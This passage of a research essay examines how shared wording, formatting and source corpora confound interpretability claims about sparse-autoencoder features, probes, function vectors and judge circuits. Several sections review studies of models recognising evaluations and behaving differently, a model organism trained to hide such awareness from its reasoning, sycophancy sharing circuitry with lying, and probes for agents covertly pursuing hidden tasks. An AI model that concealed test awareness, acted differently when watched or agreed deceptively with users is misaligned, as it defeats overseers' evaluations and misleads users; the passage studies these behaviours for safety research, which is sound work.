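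Work on the origins of "wait" partly supports both sides. Accuracy can rise greatly without the word, so reasoning in general doesn't need it. Kou and colleagues also cite findings that suppressing such words does little harm to some trained models' performance, and that most second thoughts after an answer confirm it. To test what the word signals, they planted arithmetic errors in partial solutions and checked whether the model soon wrote "wait" or a similar word. But in one model, OLMo-3, reinforcement learning made these words a better indicator of errors, though the model also became more likely to write them in general. In such a model, a feature for "wait" may carry information about mistakes.

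A feature may also respond to both the words and the reasoning. Ma and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, but their design does less to rule it out than they acknowledge. They used paraphrases only for features that had passed the insertion test. For the other 74% of candidates, they showed that the words are enough to raise the activation, but not that reasoning without the words fails to raise it, so they didn't establish that those features detect only words.

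Finally, inserting three words into a passage makes the text odd, and a feature could be reacting to the disruption. In the one configuration with a breakdown, placing the words at the very start worked best in about 70% of cases, and that hardly produces natural prose. Ma and colleagues answer that some of their strategies preserve the words' usual neighbours, and that Gemini's counterexamples are fluent. The second answer is better, but it covers only the features that went on to the second test. Inserting random words as a control would measure the effect of disruption directly.

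### Features for longer stretches of text

In *Beyond Token Scale* (September 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues accept the criticism but blame the way researchers train sparse autoencoders. They argue that an autoencoder that reconstructs each token separately will use its features to represent wording. They instead trained one on activations averaged over spans of 32 to 512 tokens. A single "wait" contributes little to such an average, whereas a change of plan may affect many tokens.

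The researchers searched the dictionary for features matching five kinds of reasoning, fixed a threshold for each feature, and tested the features on new passages. For backtracking, the span-based feature detected 66% of passages that still described a change of plan but had lost cue words such as "wait". The features from two token-based autoencoders detected less than 5%. The researchers also tested passages that kept the cue words but had no reasoning, and report that the span-based features mostly did not activate on them. On the original passages, one of the token-based autoencoders did best, as one would expect if it relied on their wording.

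These results suggest that the model represents something about backtracking beyond the usual words, and that token-based autoencoders tend to miss it. They don't show that the model uses this information when it reasons. Rewriting the passages might also have introduced new recurring words, and the feature still missed a third of the rewritten passages.

Two other papers bear on the same dispute. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) encodes whole reasoning steps and reports that its features predict whether a step is correct at least 10% more accurately than always guessing the more common answer. This result shows only that the features correlate with correctness. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) finds that the features active during written reasoning are closely tied to syntax, which fits the sceptical view.

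Some models write solutions without the usual words, so researchers could test features on unedited text. In the sample that Kou and colleagues examined, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B solved 91.4% of the mathematics problems but wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens, and it did not substitute phrases such as "hold on". If a supposed reflection feature is active where this model corrects a step, the word "wait" can't be the reason.

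## Common formatting: probes for evaluation awareness and vectors for tasks

Prompt sets can share a layout as well as words. A multiple-choice question has labelled options whatever its subject, and looks unlike a message typed to a chatbot. If all the examples of a concept have the same layout, a component that responds to the layout will seem to represent the concept. This problem affects probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. It also affects function vectors, which summarise a task that a prompt shows by example, and circuits in models that grade text.

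### The original evidence for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when someone is testing it. A model with this ability could behave well in safety tests and worse in ordinary use. Asking the model whether it is being tested is unreliable because the question suggests a test, so some researchers have looked for the answer in its activations.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probe they relied on most came from 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", with the options "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". At each layer, the probe's direction is the average activation at the answer letter when the answer was yes, minus the average when it was no. A new prompt's score is how far its activations point in this direction,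 averaged over its tokens.

They kept the layer where the probe worked best on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), whose prompts come either from tests or from deployment, meaning ordinary use. The probe's AUROC there was 0.816, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment prompt, so 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters.

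The probe also transferred to datasets not used to build it. It separated benchmark questions, such as those in school mathematics and graduate-level science, from everyday requests in two other collections. It classified every prompt in one deception dataset as a test, and 94% in another, but only 37% in a third. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the model internally represents the difference between testing and deployment.

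This is the argument from stability, with datasets as the prompt families. But the held-out test prompts came from benchmarks and the held-out deployment prompts were ordinary requests, so layout and label changed together. The training questions don't have this problem, because their yes and no versions have the same layout. Layout became a confound when the researchers used the SAD to choose among 80 layers and set a threshold, and again when they measured transfer. They noticed that prompts the probe classified as tests often had more structure, and that its mistakes included user requests that looked like benchmark mathematics problems.

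*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured how well surface features alone separate test prompts from deployment prompts in SAD. A classifier that used only the words in each prompt, ignoring their order, reached an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" were signs of a test prompt, while "write" and "me" were signs of a deployment prompt. Prompt length alone scored only 0.595, so beating a length baseline, as the original probe did, was a weak check.

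Noël also built meaningless probes by randomly swapping yes and no in the training questions and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. For four Qwen2.5 models, the scores of these probes were 70% to 116% as far from 0.5 as the scores another study had published for real probes. This is partly because the method keeps the best layer, which gives even a meaningless direction many chances to separate the two kinds of prompt.

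### Crossing context with layout

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated context from layout by building all four combinations of the two. The benchmark questions came from three well-known benchmarks, and the user messages came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. A language model rewrote some of the user messages as benchmark questions. For tests with a conversational layout, Devbunova used opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogue.

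User messages were much shorter than benchmark questions, with a median of 113 characters against 248. Devbunova therefore sampled messages to match the benchmark lengths, which left 1,076 prompts in each of these two classes. The standard probe, built for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learned from these two classes only, as in earlier work. A second probe learned from all four combinations. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation, using activations from layer 24:

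| Prompts | Context | Layout | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | evaluation | conversational | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | deployment | conversational | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten user messages | deployment | benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications matched the layout almost perfectly, regardless of context. The reported results for other layers were nearly the same. When a rewrite changed only the tone of the user messages, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation, so a formal tone was not enough to cause the errors. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites accidentally included answers, which hid part of the effect. The probe classified only 55–70% of these rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed the answers.

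The 94.5% is strong evidence that the probe doesn't detect where a prompt came from, but weaker evidence about what the model recognises. A user's request with four lettered options added looks like a test, so a model that did recognise tests might well take it for one. The 0% for MuTual is even weaker evidence about recognition. One opening line of a conversation gives little sign of a test, so even a good probe for recognition might miss it.

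By the same reasoning, the second probe's perfect score on these lines is suspicious. The probe may have learned to recognise the source dataset, a confound that crossing context with layout does not remove. Both probes also classified every prompt from two safety benchmarks as deployment. Devbunova claims only that standard probes fail to isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it. That conclusion holds up well, although the study tested only linear probes on one model.

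### Later studies of a real signal

Noël also tested whether the wording of the training prompts matters, by combining six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of announcing deployment. This gave 36 pairs of wordings around identical task text. Directions from the same pair but different tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For directions from different pairs, the average was 0.37. The correlation between a model's size and its score also depended on the wording, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94 across the four Qwen2.5 models.

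Noël estimates the reliability of comparisons between these models, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.018 with one wording. Unlimited test items could raise it to only 0.021, while unlimited wordings could raise it to 0.54. However, all 36 directions were scored on the same SAD prompts, so averaging over wordings would make the scores more repeatable without removing the effect of layout.

Two studies conclude that there is a real signal. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes from 16 pairs of prompts that differ in statements such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". These pairs remove layout from the training contrast, but the test prompts were still benchmark questions and chat messages. In all six models, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7. However, its score barely predicted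 whether a model would mention being in a test on a given prompt. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 and was mostly no better than for a random direction. Adding the probe's direction to the activations made models mention tests more, so the direction has some causal influence.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models directly whether prompts were tests. On Devbunova's crossed prompts, the best of 32 runs had an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.491 on these prompts, compared with 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts. But a probe trained on SAD prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on reworded versions of other SAD prompts, even where rewording sharply reduced a model's own accuracy. The researchers take this as evidence of a representation that does not depend on format.

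The inference is doubtful because they tested the probe on rewordings, not on the crossed prompts, which would have been a much harder test. A rewording may keep the options and general form of a question, and surface features separate the original SAD prompts almost perfectly.

Their steering results are more persuasive evidence that the direction affects behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the direction at three layers changed results on three tasks, while random directions did not. Contrary to the usual worry that models behave better in tests, steering towards "evaluation" made the model comply with more harmful requests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) gives a reason for caution about all such experiments: a steering direction may overlap with the direction for refusing requests, so it could change refusals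 directly, whether or not the model recognises that it is being tested.

Models may also use layout to identify tests. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked small models to classify prompts and explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the stated reasons. The share fell to about 60% in models with 12 billion or slightly more, whose explanations more often referred to a known benchmark or the purpose of the prompt. Stated reasons aren't always the real ones, but the pattern suggests that some models identify tests by their layout. In such a model, a probe that tracks layout could partly match the model's judgments about whether it is being tested, even if the probe doesn't detect those judgments.

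To settle this, researchers need to know whether the model took each prompt for a test, which they can't learn from the dataset label. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) found a way to get this information in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on documents about a fictional family of models that add the sign "§" to an answer whenever they believe they are in a test. Further training discouraged the model from discussing tests in its written reasoning.

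When its instructions identified it as one of these models, it added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but to only 5.0% on HarmBench, a safety benchmark of harmful requests. The HarmBench figure rose to 94.3% when the instructions also described the conversation as an evaluation. The model therefore seems to add the sign when it recognises a test, but unless it is told about the test, it mostly recognises those that look like exam questions.

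Donnelly and colleagues then applied ten probes built from the original model, and none predicted the sign reliably. This is discouraging, since the model used such conspicuous cues. The extra training might have changed the activations enough to make the probes less accurate, but the probes' earlier success at separating benchmarks from chat does not guarantee that they detect recognition.

### Vectors that summarise a task

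A language model given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" will usually continue with "dirty", although the prompt doesn't name the task. A small set of attention heads carries much of the information about such tasks. The sum of their outputs is called a function vector, and adding it to the activations on a different prompt can make the model do the same task. Because function vectors work in varied contexts, researchers have often treated them as representing the concept itself, such as "opposite".

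Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this with seven concepts, including opposites, synonyms, plurals and past tenses. Each concept appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They gave two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, or 1,050 in total. They then ranked every attention head by causal effect and, separately, by similarity across formats.

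To measure causal effect, they spoiled the examples so that they no longer showed a relation, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →". They then patched in the head's average output from intact prompts and calculated

effect = P(right answer, with the head patched) − P(right answer, without patching)

averaged over prompts, concepts and formats. The heads with the largest effects supply the function vector.

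The researchers measured how similar a head's outputs were for every pair of prompts. They then calculated the rank correlation between these similarities and a table containing 1 for each pair with the same concept and 0 for every other pair. A head scores highly if its output for opposites in French resembles its output for opposites in multiple-choice questions more than its output for plurals in either format. They summed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads and called the result a concept vector.

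The two rankings put almost entirely different heads at the top. The table shows how many heads their top 5, 20, 50 and 100 have in common:

| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

The longer lists, of 100 heads each, share 28 heads, whereas two random lists of that length would share about 10 of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads. But only a few heads have a measurable causal effect, so the overlap at the top of the lists matters most, and it is close to zero.

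The function vectors depended heavily on format. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question were very similar across concepts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal. The concept vectors grouped by concept instead, though they still varied somewhat with format.

Three heads in this model were among the ten with the largest causal effect in every format, but their outputs for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice questions.

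### What the vectors do when added to a prompt

To test steering, Opiełka and colleagues used prompts with three examples of one concept, such as opposites, followed by two examples of English words translated into French. The model normally continues translating. They added a vector for the first concept and measured whether the model switched to it.

One prompt ended with the word "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49%, and "sweet" only 2%. The table shows which continuation gained most after steering towards opposites, and by how many percentage points:

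| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | start of a French word for "sweet", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

In these multiple-choice prompts, a model writes the bracket before the letter of its answer. The function vector had encoded this formatting along with the concept.

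The example probably overstates how well concept vectors work, because the researchers chose the steering strength and the number of heads using prompts about opposites. Across concepts, function vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects when the formats differed. Concept vectors also had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples, so they seem to strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests but cannot start one.

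### Causal effect without format invariance

An obvious objection is that patching within one format favours heads specific to that format. Opiełka and colleagues therefore took activations from intact prompts in one format and patched them into spoiled prompts in another. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, where the last two columns count the heads that also belonged to the original top five of each kind:

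| From | Into | Largest effect of any head | Function-vector heads in the top 5 | Concept-vector heads in the top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | French | 0.22 | 4 | 0 |
| English | multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
| French | English | 0.41 | 4 | 0 |
| French | multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | English | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | French | 0.12 | 4 | 0 |

Patching across formats again found the causal heads and none of the concept-vector heads. The result is convincing for patching into open-ended prompts, but patching into multiple-choice prompts had so little effect that the ranking of heads may not mean much.

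So the heads that are stable across formats may not be the ones with a causal effect on the task. The concept-vector heads' stability isn't spurious, at least for these formats, because the researchers varied the format. But patching gives no evidence that the model normally relies on these heads to do the task. The function-vector heads do have a causal effect, although their outputs change with the format. Selecting heads for stability would therefore pick the wrong ones here, even without a shared confound.

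Adding the outputs of the concept-vector heads can change an answer, so these heads can't be called idle. But the settings that worked best multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15, so the experiment is better evidence of what the model can respond to than of what it ordinarily uses. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads might identify the task for other heads to carry out, or might belong to a backup circuit.

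### Circuits in models that grade text

Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers, and the verdict can depend on the format they request for it. Gemma-3-12B, for instance, rated the similarity of two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for the cause in five models and five tasks, such as judging grammar or the sentiment of reviews.

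For each task, they used the same texts to trace one circuit for ratings from 1 to 5 and another for labels such as yes and no. In one comparison in Gemma-3-12B, three of 17 attention heads belonged to both circuits, nine only to the rating circuit and five only to the label circuit. They interpret the connections found in both circuits as a shared evaluator, and the rest as parts that turn its judgement into the required format. On this interpretation, the judgement is stable and the inconsistency comes from the formatting parts.

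They also tested whether the circuits survive a change of prompt, using the overlap between circuits traced on two halves of the same data as a realistic ceiling. That overlap isn't perfect, because each half contains different examples. If it were 0.6, an overlap of 0.6 after rewording would mean that the rewording had made no detectable difference. Without the ceiling, the same result might look like a serious change.

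Circuits traced again on prompts with paraphrased instructions overlapped the originals about as much as the two halves overlapped each other. Renaming the field labels, which mark the parts of a prompt, noticeably reduced the overlap. The circuits do matter to the judgement, because in 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 of the traced connections recovered nearly all of it, while restoring random connections recovered almost none.

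A researcher who had only paraphrased the instructions would have reported a circuit as stable as the data allow. But those paraphrases did not change the labels, which turned out to matter. The overlap measure also ignores position, so it could miss some changes.

The rating and yes-or-no prompts had matching structures, so some connections in the evaluator shared by both circuits may only locate the labelled parts of the prompt. Tracing both circuits with one set of labels and then another would show which shared connections remain when the labels change.

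## One source corpus: meanings that hold only within a dataset

Prompts from one corpus share a layout, and they also tend to have similar subjects, sentence lengths and turns of phrase. Nobody could list everything they have in common. A component can therefore have a clear meaning in every sample from one corpus and a different meaning in another corpus.

### Three meanings for one neuron

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave the first well-known demonstration of the problem. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a 2018 language model. The sentences came from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT adds a special marker to each sentence, and its 768 final activations at that marker serve as a summary of the sentence.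 The researchers treated each of these activations as a neuron and found the ten sentences in a corpus that activated it most.

Neuron 221 seemed to have a different meaning in each of three corpora:

| Corpus | Sentences that activated neuron 221 most |
|---|---|
| Quora questions | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | Historical events, in sentences that begin with a date |
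| Novels | People taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. They knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were the most activating ones or a random selection. The sets covered 25 randomly chosen neurons, 33 random directions in BERT's activations, and 29 random selections of sentences. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons but only 14% of the random selections. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

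Both annotators also found a pattern for 82% of the random directions, so these looked as meaningful as the neurons. A clear pattern among the top sentences is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning. The samples were small, and some annotators found patterns much more readily than others, but neither problem is likely to explain a gap between 80% and 14%.

Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed the illusion because they changed the corpus. If they had divided the Quora questions into ten prompt sets instead, neuron 221 would probably have responded to songs in all ten.

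### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving in that direction leads to more sentences with the concept.
- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but it works only in the region of activation space that one dataset occupies.
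- A local concept is just a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which the concept becomes more common.

A linear classifier could tell the four corpora apart with high accuracy, so they occupy different regions of BERT's embedding space. Local clusters help explain why even random directions seemed meaningful. BERT places similar sentences near one another, and the sentences furthest along any direction are often close neighbours, so they are often similar.

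To look for directions that work across corpora, the researchers took 915 common words and sorted sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation. They then checked whether each word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. By chance, 1.7% of neuron-word pairs would show such a trend. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of pairs did, but only 1.9% did in all four, so most trends that looked systematic in one corpus were missing from at least one other. Some global directions do seem to exist, because unrelated trends in the four corpora would have coincided for only about 0.5% of pairs.

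This study's percentages may not apply to current models, because BERT is an old model and the study used a single summary vector per sentence, mostly from the last layer. But researchers who use sparse autoencoders also have to choose a corpus, both to train the autoencoder and to label its features.

### How autoencoder features depend on training text

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with identical settings, trained on activations from the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. One was trained on chatbot conversations and the other on the Pile, a large mixture of web pages, books, code and academic writing. The paper tests how well each can represent the refusal direction, which is the model's average activation on harmful instructions minus its average on harmless ones.

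The two autoencoders were fairly close on general measures. On chat text, the one trained on chat explained 81% of the variation in activations, and the one trained on the Pile explained 75%. But it took more than 32 features from the Pile autoencoder to reconstruct the refusal direction better than a single feature from the chat autoencoder did. One of the three Pile features that contributed most was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The suggested reason is that harmful instructions are rare in the Pile, so a dictionary of limited size gains little from including a feature for them.

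The autoencoder's training text mattered more than the version of the model. An autoencoder trained on chat text with the base model represented refusal better than one trained on the Pile with the chat model. So a concept missing from an autoencoder's features may still be present in the model.

The study trained only one autoencoder for each combination of text and model, which is a weakness because autoencoders also vary by chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed nothing but the random starting weights and found that the resulting autoencoders for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their 131,000 features. A similar figure for two autoencoders trained on different corpora would therefore not be evidence that the corpora made a difference.

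The amount of text also matters. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens with others trained on fewer. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a strict match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million.

Even with a fixed autoencoder, a feature may not carry over to new text. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for features that show whether a question is answerable, and found that these features performed inconsistently outside the original domain.

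### How one corpus becomes several prompt families

Researchers often make several prompt families from a single dataset. For example, a set of trivia questions can supply true-or-false statements, multiple-choice questions, a French translation and a chatty version of each question. These four families are less independent than they look because they share the same subjects, level of difficulty and errors in the answer key.

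Many question sets supply only right answers, so researchers have to add wrong ones. If they take these at random from other questions, some will be obviously unsuitable, such as a river given as the author of a novel. A component that detects such mismatches would seem to detect falsehood in every family made from that dataset.

Rewriting prompts from several unrelated corpora with a language model risks giving them a shared style that the originals lacked, because the model may reuse certain phrases or sentence structures.

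### A shared circuit for sycophancy and lying

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that sycophancy shares a circuit with lying, and that sycophantic models therefore detect the error but still agree. Pandey ranks attention heads by how much their output differs between prompts with right and wrong answers, then compares the top-ranked heads across tasks.

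| Task | Prompts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user states an answer to a question and asks "Am I correct?" | TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions |
| Factual lying | The model judges whether a stated answer is true or false | TriviaQA, but different questions |
| Instructed lying | The model is told to assert a wrong answer, or to answer honestly | Questions paired with answers |
| Opinion | The model agrees or disagrees with a claim such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza" | Claims generated for the study |

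In twelve models from five companies, 40% to 87% of the top heads for sycophancy were also top heads for factual lying, with a median of 67%. By chance, about one head would overlap. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same. Much of the evidence comes from one dataset, TriviaQA, which supplied the data for this comparison and for two further experiments. These tested whether a probe for sycophancy can detect factual lying and whether the circuit survives training against sycophancy.

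That alone is no reason to presume a confound, and Pandey ran several relevant controls. The two tasks used different questions, so particular names or facts are unlikely to explain why the heads match. When Pandey replaced factual lying with another question-answering task, Gemma-2-2B kept an overlap of 13 heads if the new task required judging correctness, but only 5 if it did not. Most importantly, Pandey repeated the comparison on a second dataset, Natural Questions, in two models. The overlap was again 13 of 15 in Gemma-2-2B, and 47 of 72 in Llama-3.3-70B. The heads' importance scores on the two datasets correlated at about 0.99. A quirk of TriviaQA is therefore an unlikely explanation, at least in these two models.

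The controls don't rule out some narrower possibilities. Both datasets consist of short factual questions, and if the same procedure produced the wrong answers for both, the heads might respond to some trace of that procedure. The sycophancy and factual-lying prompts also both require the model to check a stated answer, so the two tasks may be more similar than their names suggest.

Instructed lying is a better test of generality because its prompts are less similar, but the results are mixed. In Qwen3-8B, 25 of the top 34 heads matched those for sycophancy. In Gemma-2-2B, only 6 of 15 did, barely more than the 5 in the control that did not involve correctness. But when Pandey patched individual connections in Gemma-2-2B, their effects correlated above 0.97 across the three tasks.

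The opinion task doesn't use TriviaQA. Many of the same heads were important for it in five models, but their outputs pointed in a direction nearly orthogonal to the one for factual correctness. This can't settle whether the factual signal depends on the source, because the opinion prompts both changed the source and removed the right answer. Mistaken beliefs about arithmetic, or about a document in the prompt, would change the source but still have a right answer.

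Even if the same heads matter everywhere, their roles may differ. Setting the shared heads to zero raised sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B from 28% to 81% and left its factual accuracy almost unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, the same intervention lowered sycophancy by 61 percentage points.

### The source left in the crossed evaluation data

The crossed prompts for evaluation awareness, which Devbunova built to separate context from layout, still have a possible source confound:

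| Context | Layout | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | benchmark | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K |
| Evaluation | conversational | MuTual |
| Deployment | conversational | ShareGPT |
| Deployment | benchmark | ShareGPT, rewritten by DeepSeek-V3 |

Both deployment groups come from ShareGPT, and neither evaluation group does. DeepSeek-V3 was told to keep each message's purpose and necessary information when rewriting, so much of the original subject matter should survive. A probe trained on all four groups could therefore classify them almost perfectly by detecting what ShareGPT users typically write about, without representing evaluation at all. This is an inference from the study's design, not one of its findings.

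The probe classified every prompt in the safety benchmarks as deployment, which helps somewhat in working out what it detects. A probe that detected evaluation should have labelled these prompts as evaluation, and so should one that labelled everything from outside ShareGPT that way. But the result fits a probe that detects requests for help with a task, which are common in both ShareGPT and safety benchmarks.

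Additional ShareGPT messages used as test questions would separate these explanations. For example, a researcher could add a sentence to these messages saying that an examiner will grade the answer, and add an irrelevant sentence of the same length to a matching set of deployment prompts. The existing probe should classify the first set as evaluation if it detects context, but both sets as deployment if it detects the source. The reverse case, in which real users ask a chatbot for help with benchmark questions, would be a useful second check.

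Heidari and colleagues built their probe from paired prompts, which avoid this problem because both prompts in a pair contain the same task, but the datasets they tested it on still have the problem.

### Does a diverse corpus solve the problem?

One reply to the BERT illusion is to use a corpus that already contains many kinds of text. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) make this argument in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* for their study of neurons that promote one particular next word. They took prompts from the Pile, and each of the 50 sets they examined came from at least two of its component datasets, with 36 coming from four or more. They also expect these neurons to behave more consistently than the ones in BERT, but acknowledge that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

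The BERT study suggests that this could happen often. The ranges of a neuron's top ten activations in two corpora overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than every top sentence from the other. If researchers had pooled the two corpora, the top ten in these cases would all have come from one of them, and the neuron would have seemed to have a single meaning. A diverse corpus therefore helps most when researchers examine its parts separately.

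A diverse corpus can also contain too little of the relevant text. The Pile is one of the most varied public text collections, but the autoencoder trained on it mostly failed to capture refusal.

### Variety and volume

Research on truthfulness probes, which try to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, suggests that adding datasets helps more than adding examples. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a probe on a single dataset, TruthfulQA. It was 82% accurate on new questions from that dataset but only 54% accurate on eight others, where guessing would give 50%. Training on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task raised accuracy on the same eight to 69%, although none of the eight involved a kind of task used in training. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

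This is good evidence for variety, but the datasets had one source in common. The researchers usually had GPT-4-turbo write wrong answers for text-generation datasets that lacked them, so a probe could succeed partly by recognising GPT-4-turbo's style. That may explain why a probe also trained on the two news-summary datasets scored 90% and 96% on them, but 67% to 83% on the other six. It can't explain all the results, because another version of the probe scored 73% and 71% on Story Cloze and CoPA, two unfamiliar datasets that come with their own wrong options.

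Adding examples chosen to break a specific confound may help more than adding variety in general. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained some probes on statements about the locations of cities and their negations. "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false, but both mention a city and the country it belongs to. A probe that detects only this association would fail on the negated statements.

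More recent work shows that the amount of training data can matter too. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts in 28 families to train probes that detect knowing falsehoods. They increased the training set from about 3,000 transcripts to 153,000, taking equal numbers from each family in all but the full set, and tested whether the probes could detect AI agents secretly pursuing a second task. Performance was still improving at the largest size.

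The two results don't necessarily conflict. Liu and colleagues used up to 800 examples per dataset, while Hollinsworth and colleagues increased theirs from about 100 per family to an average of more than 5,000 and set a harder test. The 28 families are also less varied than they might seem, since 19 of them consist of existing datasets with follow-up questions such as "Did you answer accurately?"

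Hollinsworth and colleagues also ran a test in which the probe could not rely on the source of the text. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely, in transcripts with the same structure. The probe separated the two models with an AUROC of 0.995. The wording of the prompts could not have contributed to this result, though some other difference between the models might have.

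A probe that works on many datasets may not have found a single global concept. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) find both general and domain-specific directions for truth, and the specific ones work better for changing a model's behaviour. They suggest that a general direction may be a combination of specific ones, which would resemble a sum of dataset-level concepts in BERT. They also warn that a detector trained on many datasets may still miss new kinds of deception.

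## How to find a regularity that no prompt set varied

Comparing prompts with each other cannot reveal a property they all share, so finding one requires something from outside the prompt sets. This can be ordinary text to compare the prompts with, a baseline that predicts the result from surface properties alone, or an intervention that changes what the prompts have in common.

### Listing the constants

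The easiest method is to list everything that all the prompts share. Wu and colleagues print their templates, so anyone can do this for their data. Their 14 templates for the indirect object task combine seven wordings with two name orders. All 14 join the names with "and" and end in "to", as the original fifteen did. Their 30 templates for subject-verb agreement all begin with "The", and the first noun is always the second word. These templates do vary in whether the first or second noun determines the verb, so a head that always picked out the first noun couldn't explain good performance on all of them.

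With more prompts, a program can do most of the work:

1. Choose properties that a program can compute, such as each word and punctuation mark, the prompt's length, its source, and the position of the key word counted from the start and from the end.
2. For each property, find the share of prompts that have it in each family, and keep the lowest of these shares, s.
3. Find the share r of passages that have it in a reference text, ideally the kind of text that the claim is meant to cover.
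4. Investigate the properties for which s is close to 1 and r is well below 1, starting with the largest difference s − r.

The lowest share matters more than the average because a single family without the property is enough to test it. The difference between a property's share in the prompts and its share in the reference text is a better guide than the ratio. If "and" and a rare word both occur in every prompt, but "and" occurs in 40% of reference sentences and the rare word in 0.1%, the ratios are 2.5 and 1,000. Ranking by ratio could therefore place "and" below dozens of rare words. The differences are 0.60 and 0.999, both large enough to notice.

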